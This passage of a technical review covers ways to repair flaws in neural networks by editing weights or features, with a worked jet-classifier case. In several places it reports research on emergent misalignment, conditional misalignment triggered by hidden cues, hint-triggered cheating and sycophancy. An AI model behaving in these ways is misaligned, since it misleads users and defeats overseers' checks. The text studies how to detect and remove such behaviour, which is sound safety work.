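where z is the feature's current activation and z₀ its activation in the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 2, an activation of 5 costs 9λ and an activation of 1 costs nothing. Features that misalignment makes less active get the reverse penalty.

Penalizing the same 20 features worked on all six kinds of harmful training data. At one setting of λ, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by 4% in relative terms and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random features did not help. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's tests, penalizing the 20 features was a better compromise than preventative steering, though they didn't compare it with CAFT.

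The protection weakened when they trained for more epochs (passes through the data), even with the penalty in place. They searched the same layer again and found other features that could steer the model toward misalignment, so the model had probably become misaligned through features outside the original 20. Adding the new features to the penalty kept misalignment lower. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalized movement along a persona vector. Nadaf's hard projection still worked after a second epoch.

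### Recognizing the feature in time

All these methods depend on someone knowing what to block. SHIFT requires the least advance knowledge, since a reviewer can notice an irrelevant feature without having suspected it. But the reviewer has to recognize that the feature is irrelevant, which is easy for gender in a profession classifier and might not be easy for a subtler flaw. Marks and colleagues also knew which flaw they had introduced.

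Preventative steering needs a description of the trait before training starts. CAFT and BLOCK-EM can find directions or features that nobody named beforehand, but they first need a model that misbehaves. BLOCK-EM selects features by their effects, so nobody has to understand them, but it needs a test that detects the misbehavior.

Reusing features from an earlier failure would make this much easier. BLOCK-EM's results are encouraging, and Nadaf found that persona directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones. But Drake and Eberstadt found much weaker overlap between the directions that different harmful datasets produced. Removing the direction for insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce its misalignment. A set of 20 features may cover more cases than a single direction.

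Some alternatives don't require an internal feature. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models consistently developed emergent misalignment, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Early stopping probably wouldn't have helped the profession classifier, because the unwanted clue fits the training data perfectly from the start.

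Inoculation prompting works like preventative steering but uses words instead of a vector. The training prompts ask for the bad behavior, so the model doesn't have to change its character to produce it. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, which was better than projecting out the direction. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained this way can still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues, which are hard to predict. A low rate of misaligned answers on standard questions is weak evidence that the trait is gone, including for methods that edit features.

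## Networks whose weights are themselves readable

A sparse autoencoder's features describe a network's activations, so someone editing the network still has to work out which weights to change. A generalized additive model doesn't require this step, and some researchers want neural networks that don't either. They train networks whose individual weights have a meaning, or they rewrite a trained network's weights as a sum of simple parts.

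### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI present transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls from 100% to its target, usually by halfway through training. Each unit ends up with only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

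The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

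The circuit for quotation marks has two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one unit is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

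The two units and the two attention channels that read them have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Reversing the sign of the weight that feeds the second unit's value into the attention head should make the model close strings with the wrong mark. An editor can use the other 32 connections to see where else changes to these parts might have an effect.

Reading a circuit can also reveal a flaw. To predict whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

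They did not try to repair this flaw. Changing the threshold would not be enough, because a short flat list with one open bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, more than the long nested list gives. The head would have to count brackets instead of averaging them.

### How many single weights have a clear role

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may matter elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for each weight's role across all kinds of text. They deleted one weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. The function could cover at most half of the text. They counted the weight as interpretable if keeping it only where the function applied prevented at least three quarters of the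 damage from deleting it everywhere, and keeping it only in the other places prevented at most a quarter.

By the strictest version of this test, which used ten new samples of text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable description. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories, 1.5% in its dense counterpart, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable description.

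For those weights, an editor can predict where a deletion will have most of its effect. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the better model have no such description, so sparsity alone doesn't make a network fully readable.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. Part of this gap comes from units that become permanently inactive during training, which better methods might prevent. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse networks ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

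### Carrying a change to a dense model

Since developers will keep using dense models, Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to act as readable copies of a dense one. They connected the two with bridges, small translators placed before every attention step and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that turns them back. Besides learning to predict code, the sparse model and the bridges learned two things:

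- The translated activations should match the other model's real activations.
- A run that starts in one model and switches to the other partway through should give the same output as the dense model.

To test an edit, they gave both models code with a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they picked the channel that represents the type of quotation mark and calculated how its activation would differ for a single-quoted string. The bridge then translated this difference for the dense model:

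new h = h + s(a′ − a)r

Here h is the dense model's activation vector, a and a′ are the channel's activations for the two kinds of string, r is the bridge's vector for that channel, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply as s increased.

In a second test, the dense model read a line ending in "return True", which needs a line break after it. Setting a channel to the value it would have after "while True" made the model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

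This is the most direct evidence that a change to a readable network can carry over to an ordinary one, but it is steering, because the dense model's weights never changed. To complete the write-back, a developer would have to change the dense weights so that they add the vector, perhaps with a rank-one edit like the one that repaired Qwen's loops. The experiment also covers only two hand-picked channels in four-layer models, and it reports effects on the intended answer but not on other code. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by building a sparse copy for only one important subject, such as deception or refusals.

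### Splitting finished weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from a network that someone has already trained, and writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each component measures how far the input points along v and adds that amount of u to the output. The remainder, Δ, is the part of the matrix that the components don't capture. As in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, there can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

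Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Braun and colleagues' attribution-based version, from early 2025, looked for components that add up to the network's weights, are simple, and matter for as few inputs as possible. To estimate which components mattered, it used attribution, a measure of each one's influence on the output. But each component could span the whole network, so storing one took as much memory as storing the network.

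Later that year, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a stochastic version, which uses components of single matrices, as in the formula above, and tests them by random deletion. For each input, a helper network gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g) × (a random number between 0 and 1)

A component with an importance of 1 always stays. One with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, so the network has to work without it. The training loss is roughly

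(change in the network's output) + λ × (total importance) + μ × (size of Δ)

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain why a network's output must stay the same when any combination of its unimportant components is deleted. Without this requirement, a method could create a separate component for every training input and label all the others unimportant. It would reproduce every output perfectly but reveal nothing about the network. Two components that cancel each other out could also look unimportant if the test only ever deleted both, and an editor who then deleted just one would unexpectedly change the output.

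Random deletions rarely hit the most damaging combinations, so the 2026 version also searches for those. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to decompose a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, except for the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 components were in use, and a typical token needed 205 of them.

The decomposition is far from exact. With only the important components, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did a tenth of the way through its training. A longer search than the one used to train the decomposition found sets of "unimportant" components whose deletion ruined the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think this second failure may be acceptable if nobody would make those deletions in practice.

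### Rewriting an emoticon

They then tried an edit by hand. Six components in one MLP matrix responded specifically to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one of them and replaced what it writes:

new W = W + (u′ − u)vᵀ

The new vector u′ raises the probability of the letter "o", so the model turns emoticons into surprised faces. This edit is a patch because the rest of the matrix is unchanged.

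The edit worked, but a LoRA trained on 947 examples worked better, changing other text less than the edit did, both near the emoticons and elsewhere. A LoRA trained on only 10 examples did better than the edit near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. Fine-tuning also depended on the decomposition, because Bushnaq and colleagues chose the training examples by where the component was important. They call the case cherry-picked because the model had so few components for emoticons and those components seemed to do nothing else.

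### Deleting and swapping two memorized completions

Decomposing only what a repair needs takes much less computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) splits the training text into target text, which the components must explain, and ordinary text, where Δ can account for whatever the components leave out. On one model, decomposing only its handling of CSS, a language for styling web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

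The editing test used a larger model with 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting its token vectors. The model had memorized two lines that Python programmers nearly always write the same way, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In the decomposition, 248 components mattered for these two lines, some of them for only one.

Deleting the components specific to "np" stopped the model from completing that line, and deleting those specific to "pd" had the same effect on the "pd" line. Vigouroux and Sharkey measured side effects by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. On other text it stayed below 0.01, about the difference between a 50–50 prediction and a 57–43 one. When they decomposed the target lines without any ordinary text, the components explained those lines equally well, but deleting them heavily damaged the model's predictions on other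 text.

They also swapped the output vectors of two pairs of components, after adjusting their strengths. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside real code. This is stronger evidence than deletion, because swaps were never tested during training and these were the only two pairs they tried. The side effects were somewhat larger, with a KL divergence below 0.1 on most other tokens. At 0.1, a 50–50 prediction can become 71–29.

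Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that two short, memorized phrases are an easy target. They also warn that a network may have several mechanisms for the same task. If some of them are enough to reproduce the behavior, the decomposition can leave the others in Δ, where an editor won't find them.

### Components tied to activations

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, linked each component to a feature of the network's activations. Their method, ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition), uses one encoder for two purposes. It describes the activations as a few active features, like a sparse autoencoder, and feature c also switches component c on or off. The loss is

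L = (error in the matrix's output) + λ × (error in reconstructing the activations)

The encoder keeps only a few features active. The first term is computed from the matrix's own output, so training doesn't require evaluating each component by its effect many layers later.

Cao and colleagues tested edits on one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and chose some of its features as targets. For each target, they deleted the 1 to 50 components with the largest estimated effect on it, then compared the result with deleting the same number of random components. The percentages in the table are the target features' share of the total change in all features.

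| Decomposition | One target: share of change | One target: ratio to random | Several targets: share of change | Several targets: ratio to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 5.3% | 6.7 | 4.4% | 11.1 |
| Transcoder | 5.0% | 2.5 | 3.9% | 2.0 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method | 2.0% | 0.9 | 1.7% | 0.8 |

ASPD and the transcoder put almost the same share of the change on the target, though their ratios make ASPD look much more precise. Dividing each share by its ratio suggests that random deletions put about 0.8% of the change on the target with ASPD and 2% with the transcoder, so most of ASPD's lead comes from the poor results of its random deletions. On Gemma-2-2B, the transcoder had the higher ratio, 4.3 against 2.7, and both shares were little more than 1%.

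About 5% of the change fell on the target feature, which is a large share for one feature among 36,864, but the rest fell on other features. Some of those may be closely related to the target, so not all of this is necessarily damage. The test counts only tokens on which a target feature was active, so it doesn't measure harm to unrelated text. It also doesn't check whether the model's behavior changed as intended.

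The result does show that decomposition can produce readable components in a large model. A language model was shown examples from one component and a single example from outside it. It picked out the outsider 57% of the time for ASPD on Qwen and 22% for the 2026 method, compared with 20% by chance. To get this result, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that components survive deletion in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results in their tests. They still think the requirement could make edits more reliable if someone found a way to include it.

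They decomposed only one matrix of Qwen. The largest model in which they decomposed every attention and MLP matrix was GPT-2 small, and that decomposition took 442,368 components. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that decomposing a leading language model would take several orders of magnitude more scale than Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition. The result also couldn't be checked against the model's true mechanisms, because nobody knows them.

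### Editing neurons without a dictionary

An MLP's neurons are already part of the model, so using them as the readable form requires no extra training. Most researchers have been discouraged from using them because they seem to mix unrelated meanings. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 proposal by Cammarata that much of this mixture is only apparent and arises as neurons generalize repeatedly across related patterns. The proposal is a reason to study neurons directly, but it doesn't establish that editing them will work.

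Experiments that change neurons' activations are better evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that control a behavior, without choosing the behavior first. They recorded which neurons most influenced the next token in 10 million texts and grouped those that often appeared together.

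One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Switching off all six changed the predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99, while switching off six random neurons usually did almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues also kept these six and four neurons that rank among the most important in more than a fifth of all texts, and switched off the other 86,006 neurons in the same layers. The median KL divergence was then only 0.053.

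Writing such an edit into the weights is simple, because setting a neuron's column in the MLP's output matrix to zero has the same effect as switching the neuron off at every token. But Shilov and colleagues switched neurons off only at the last token of each text, and they tested a group only where at least one of its neurons seemed important. They didn't measure how a permanent deletion would affect the model's behavior on other text.

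An editor also has to find most of the neurons in the group. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the others compensated. Deleting neurons can also strengthen a behavior. When Shilov and colleagues switched off two neurons that suppress the word "fraction", the probability of "fractions" in one sentence rose from 21% to 74%.

Most of the model remains unreadable. A group of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction in only 10.3% of new texts, and for the contributions of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers in only 3.3%.

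## One flaw repaired by three methods

Most of the repairs so far are hard to compare, because researchers tried them on different networks with different flaws. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, Raphaël Bonnet-Guerrini, Johann Ioannou-Nikolaides and Troels Petersen repaired the same flaw in three ways and scored the results on the same test data. The three methods were fine-tuning the model, editing it using sparse autoencoders, and having a language model rewrite some of the weights. The researchers also knew exactly what the repaired model should output, which is rare.

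### A faint particle that changes the answer

The model, OmniLearned, analyzes jets, which are narrow, cone-shaped streams of particles that form from the quarks and gluons produced in a collision (Berkeley Lab). Bhimji, Harris and colleagues trained it on more than a billion jets from seven datasets (*OmniLearned*, 2025). It has a shared body, which turns a jet into vectors, and separate output heads for classifying jets and generating new ones.

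The classifier can pick out jets that come from W bosons. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set the cutoff of the smallest OmniLearned model so that it accepted 80% of W jets. They then added a single photon to each jet, with a thousandth of the jet's momentum. The share of W jets accepted fell to 54%, even though such a weak photon carries almost no information about the jet's origin.

Photons with less energy could even move the W score more. A photon of about 1 GeV (a unit of energy) moved it by 0.3 on average, and one of about 0.3 GeV moved it by 2.7. Charged particles did not cause such a jump.

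The flaw comes from a difference between two of the training datasets: JetClass leaves out neutral particles below certain thresholds, while JetClass-II includes some of them. This difference was easy to miss because Bhimji and colleagues describe the two datasets as sharing the same detector simulation. Each dataset also has its own classes, 10 in JetClass and 188 in JetClass-II. A model that can tell which dataset a jet came from can rule out many wrong answers, so training rewards it for treating a faint neutral particle as a sign of JetClass-II. After one photon was added to jets from JetClass, the small model put 85% of its probability on JetClass-II classes.

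### Finding the cause

OmniLearned represents each particle as a vector. A few extra vectors, called summary tokens, collect information about the whole jet for the classifier. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues first measured how much attention the summary tokens give to the added photon. In attention head b7/6, in the last block of the body, they gave 72% of their attention to a 0.3 GeV photon, even though a jet can have up to 150 particles.

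A head can attend to something without affecting the answer, so they used activation patching. They ran the model on a jet with the photon, but replaced one head's output with its output for the same jet without the photon. Then they measured how much of the photon's effect on the W score disappeared. Patching b7/6 removed 58% of it. Only two other heads, b4/0 and c1/2, accounted for much more than a tenth. Attention measurements alone would have missed b4/0, because the summary tokens hardly attend to the photon there. That head passes the clue on through the particles' vectors instead.

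Finally, they trained probes at each layer to distinguish unmodified JetClass jets from JetClass-II jets, and applied them to JetClass jets with an added photon. Through the first six blocks, the probes placed these jets between the two datasets. After that, the probes could not tell them from real JetClass-II jets, and gave more than four in five of them a probability above 99.7% of being JetClass-II.

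### An input filter and three repairs

The simplest remedy is a filter that deletes every neutral particle below the JetClass thresholds before the jet enters the network, leaving the weights unchanged. The filter also provides an exact target for a weight edit. The edited model should give the same answer on the full jet as the original model gives on the filtered jet.

The fine-tuning loss penalized changes in the output caused by faint particles, changes in the output for unmodified jets, and changes in the model's response to real physical differences, such as wider angles between particles. The third penalty was necessary because, in an early test without it, the response to one kind of physical difference fell to 26% of its original size. Training only the attention parts of the body also helped, whereas training the whole body and classifier cut the response to 42% of its original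 size.

For the second repair, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the input to each of the three attention heads. At b7/6, one feature was active on all the faint neutral particles they added, but on only 0.8% of real neutral particles in JetClass. They found similar features at the other two heads. An attention head chooses which particles to attend to by comparing keys, which it computes from the particles' vectors with a matrix W_K. If u is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

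new W_K = W_K − W_K u uᵀ

Suppose a particle's vector is 5u plus a remainder at right angles to u. The new matrix gives this vector the same key as the remainder alone, so the head can no longer pick out the particle by that feature. The feature is still in the vector, so other parts of the network can use it.

This weight edit is less selective than deleting the feature at run time, because the new matrix discards direction u for every particle, while the autoencoder can leave a particle unchanged when the feature is inactive.

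The third repair used Claude Opus 5.5 agents. Each could do calculations on the weights but could not use gradients, and had only 50 queries to a tool that ran the model. In the main version, the agents knew neither the flaw nor the filter and could only ask for the target answer on any jet. By adding particles of different types and energies, they worked out that the target answer does not depend on faint neutral ones. Most of them then, in effect, wrote the filter into the weights. They built a small detector for such particles from a few MLP units in an early block and used it to block later attention to them.

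None of the agents worked mainly on b7/6, the head that the analysis had singled out. Similarly, in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Claude repaired Qwen's loops by editing the output stage instead of the internal direction that Astra had changed. A repair that works is therefore weak evidence about where a flaw arises.

Remaining response is the change that a faint neutral particle causes in the classifier's outputs, as a share of the change it causes in the original model's outputs. Physical response is the ratio of the model's sensitivity to the original's. It is measured for three real changes in a jet, and the table shows the ratio furthest from 1. The last column is the number of free numbers needed to specify the edit, which can be smaller than the number of weights the edit alters.

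| Method | Remaining response | W jets accepted | Physical response | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54% | 1 | 0 |
| Input filter | 0.01 | 79% | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 79% | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| SAE edit | 0.11 | 78% | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Agent (median of three runs) | 0.05 | 79% | 1.01 | 10,122 |

The filter did best, so anyone who only wants a working classifier could use it and leave the weights alone. With an edit, though, people who later adapt the model don't need to know about the filter.

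The agents' repair disturbed the model least of the three. The SAE edit was the smallest by parameter count but had the largest side effect, so parameter count is a poor guide to locality. Accuracy on unmodified jets is also a poor guide, because it changed by less than 0.1 percentage points under every method.

The comparison is a little unfair to the SAE edit. The fine-tuning loss and the agents' practice scores both included the three physical changes that Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues later used for testing, and the SAE edit had no such guidance. Removing only half of each direction raised its physical response to 0.87 but also raised the remaining response to 0.30. However, the agents' edit was also the only one of the three that didn't weaken the model's response to faint charged particles, which were never part of the flaw.

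### Testing other output heads

All of these scores come from the classifier. A repair could correct the classifier's outputs but leave the false clue in the shared body, where other output heads would still use it. To test this, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues froze each repaired body and trained a new output head on it to predict a jet's mass. They measured how much one faint photon changed the prediction. The last row gives the effect of a stronger photon, above the threshold, on the unrepaired model.

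| Change in predicted mass (GeV) | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 10.6 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| SAE edit | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Agent | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Stronger photon, no repair | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

On the small model, the two targeted edits nearly eliminated the effect, while fine-tuning left about half of it. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the targeted edits repaired the cause, not just the symptom. Fine-tuning probably changed what reached the existing classifier but left enough of the clue in the body for a new output head to use. On the larger models, fine-tuning reduced the effect to about that of the stronger photon, so this isn't a general weakness of the method.

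The methods rank differently on the generator. On the small model, a 0.3 GeV photon changed the mass of a generated jet by 1.1% before repair, and all three methods reduced this to 0.2% or 0.3%. Fine-tuning also repaired the generator on the medium and large models, but two of the three agent runs on the medium model and one of three on the large model left it as sensitive as before.

The classifier's scores for the other JetClass classes also recovered. With one added photon, the small model had accepted between 12% and 61% of the jets in each of the nine signal classes. After any of the repairs, it accepted at least 74% of each class. This is a weaker test of transfer because the fine-tuning loss and the agents' target both covered the outputs for all the classes.

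### Larger models and repeated runs

The SAE edit left a remaining response of 0.11 in the small model, 0.35 in the medium one and 0.58 in the large one. The autoencoders found the same feature in all three models, so reading the feature was probably not the problem. In the large model, the clue reaches the output through many attention heads. The strongest accounts for only 25% of the response, and five others account for 10% to 17% each. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues edited four heads, so the clue could still reach the output through the others.

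The agents' edits worked at every model size, with a remaining response of 0.03 on the medium model and 0.04 on the large one, but they varied from run to run. Across runs with the same prompt on the small model, the remaining error (the distance to the target answers as a share of the original distance) ranged from 0.08 to 0.23. The edits changed between 142 and 10,267 parameters, and the smallest suppressed the response to faint particles almost as well as the median run. A run on the small model cost between $9 and $16 and took at most two and a half hours, so a developer could afford several runs and keep the best.

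The agents' success may not extend to other kinds of network. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks of this type, and no agent, including Claude Opus 5.5, came close to matching a gradient-fitted repair of a language model.

No repair gave OmniLearned infrared safety, the formal property physicists want. An added particle's effect on an infrared-safe quantity shrinks to zero as the particle's momentum does. In the repaired models, an added particle changed the W score by only 0.04 to 0.23, but the change stayed about the same down to a momentum of 0.001 GeV.

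A network can have this property by design. *Stable and Interpretable Jet Physics with IRC-Safe Equivariant Feature Extraction* (Konar, Ngairangbam and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each particle's contribution by its share of the momentum, so the contribution goes to zero as the momentum does, whatever the network learns. These networks told quark jets from gluon jets as accurately as an unrestricted one. But the best possible test for that task is infrared-safe, so the restriction might reduce accuracy on other tasks.

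### Misbehavior without an exact target

The filter made this flaw unusually easy to specify, and developers can specify some language model misbehavior in the same way. If a model agrees with a user's wrong answer, a developer can delete the user's opinion from the prompt and use the model's new reply as the training target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train models on such targets in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They also patched activations from the prompt without the opinion into a small Gemma model while it processed the prompt with the opinion. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the opinion from 49% to 86%.

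Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found that ordinary fine-tuning on these targets reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 11.2%, but in one case lowered a model's MATH-500 score by 28 points. Their own version, which scores the model's current answers against the target during training, reduced the rate to 8.1% and largely avoided such losses. Because the target can't be better than the model's answer to the clean prompt, the method teaches no new good behavior.

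When misbehavior is broad, there may be nothing to delete. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a model that cheats only when the prompt contains a hint with one that developed emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. For the first, they could pair prompts containing hints with honest solutions, and fine-tuning on 1,000 of these pairs cut one model's cheating rate from 70.3% to 5.9%. They had no such pairs for the second, so they had to use general safety data.

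In the OmniLearned experiment's version of this problem, some agents received a description of the flaw and the desired behavior, but no target answers. They had to guess which particles counted as too faint, and their median remaining error was 0.33, compared with 0.12 for agents with the target. Agents that also received the target's full explanation, including the filter's code, reached 0.08. They improved faster too, but on the large model they did worse than agents with the target alone. For these agents, being able to check an answer mattered more than knowing why the model was wrong.

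Even the agents without a target had an advantage that most repairs lack, because they could add the false clue to any jet and see what changed. Activation patching and the choice of SAE features relied on the same kind of comparison. For a broad trait such as malice, only the looser comparison behind persona vectors is possible, between answers that show the trait and answers that don't. Those answers usually differ in many other ways, so it is harder to tell which differences inside the model an edit should remove.

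## Why edits miss their target or change other behavior

In the jet experiment, the sparse autoencoder found the same feature in models of every size, but removing it left more than half of the unwanted response in the large model and weakened the small model's response to real physical changes by about a fifth. Work on other networks suggests four possible causes: the readable form may be incomplete, the place where a behavior shows up may be a poor place to change it, other parts of the network may compensate for the edit, and features may share directions.

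### Descriptions that fail on new inputs

Researchers usually fit a readable form to a network's activations on some set of inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well such forms match the network on other inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. In the test, the models had to predict the right closing bracket at least 10 positions after its opening bracket. The first layer computes how deeply each position is nested, and the second attends to the most recent bracket still open.

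To simplify the second layer, they recorded its keys and queries (the vectors that set the attention scores) on 1,000 training strings and kept only the main directions of variation. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it.

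Another simplification had the opposite fault of understating how often the original model failed. It made each position attend only to the bracket with the highest score, which changed little until the nesting went deeper than in training. At those depths, the original model was right about 75% of the time and the simplified one slightly more often.

A likely reason for the first result is that the main directions showed whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is enough for easy strings but not for hard ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simpler example, in which a small network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With two directions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until at least four were kept.

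A description of the activations can omit a feature and still score well on the usual measures of faithfulness. If the feature accounts for 1% of the variation, the description can have an R² of 0.99 without it. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen were an extreme case.

A description used for repair most needs to explain the network's mistakes. An eight-dimensional version of the bracket model explained some of the original model's errors at familiar depths. Beyond a depth of ten, the two models made different errors, so anyone using the simplified model to diagnose the original's errors there would have corrected the wrong thing.

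Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in small, four-layer models that predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the model still predicted the characters the original had gotten right. When they simplified a head that copies words from earlier in the code, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in programming languages the model hadn't been trained on. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and there was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java. Simplifying a whole circuit at once, rather than a single head, could produce larger errors.

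A replacement network would inherit all these mismatches. A patch would not, but its editor still couldn't correct behavior that the description leaves out.

### Finding a behavior and choosing where to edit

Editors often look for the layer that carries a behavior and make their change there. The developers of ROME chose its default layer this way, using causal tracing. The method adds noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, so that the model loses the answer, and then restores the original activations at one place in the network. If p is the probability of the correct answer, then

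tracing effect = (p with noise and restored activations) − (p with noise)

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A large tracing effect at a layer means that the activations there contain much of the information that the noise removed.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better where the tracing effect is larger, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at ROME's default layer and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

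A ceiling effect may explain part of this. ROME achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at its default layer, and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last. This left little variation among facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, with another model and when they scored paraphrases. Tracing also explained little additional variation when the goal was to erase a fact or strengthen it. It helped most on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, where it explained an additional 3% of the variation.

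"Does Localization Inform Editing?" attributes the mismatch between tracing and editing results to the way layers add to one running stream, so that an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing measures where information about a fact is present, not where a change would work best. The paper still credits tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average.

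Later work suggests that localization can help if it takes the planned edit into account. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired three models that write code for outdated software libraries. Such a model might pass a parameter that a function no longer accepts. For each failure, they compared the neurons that contributed most to the choice between the right and wrong token with the neurons that an unrestricted patch would use most. Only 15% to 20% of the neurons in the two sets combined appeared in both, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

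The two sets can differ. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.2 and writes 5 units toward the wrong token, so it contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1. Another has an activation of 4 but writes nothing in that direction, so it contributes 0. Shifting the result by 1 takes a change of 5 units in what the first neuron writes, but only 0.25 in what the second writes.

Even so, Gu and colleagues select neurons by their contribution to the choice between the two tokens. They compared this method with two gradient-based ones, using the same patching formula for all three. Their method repaired significantly more failures than both in three of six tests and did about as well as at least one of them in the rest. In the clearest case, it solved 61.1% of tasks, compared with 25.0% and 27.9% for the gradient-based methods. It also needed smaller changes to the chosen neurons.

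Their selection overlaps little with the unrestricted patch but still works, because editing many different sets of neurons can produce a repair. This fits Hase and colleagues' result and the jet repairs, in which none of the agents worked mainly on the attention head that patching had identified. Good localization seems to affect how large an edit must be more than whether an edit is possible.

### Other components can compensate

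An edit can also have less effect than expected because the rest of the network compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one layer of attention heads from a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. This required no retraining, because later layers compute their output from whatever is in the residual stream.

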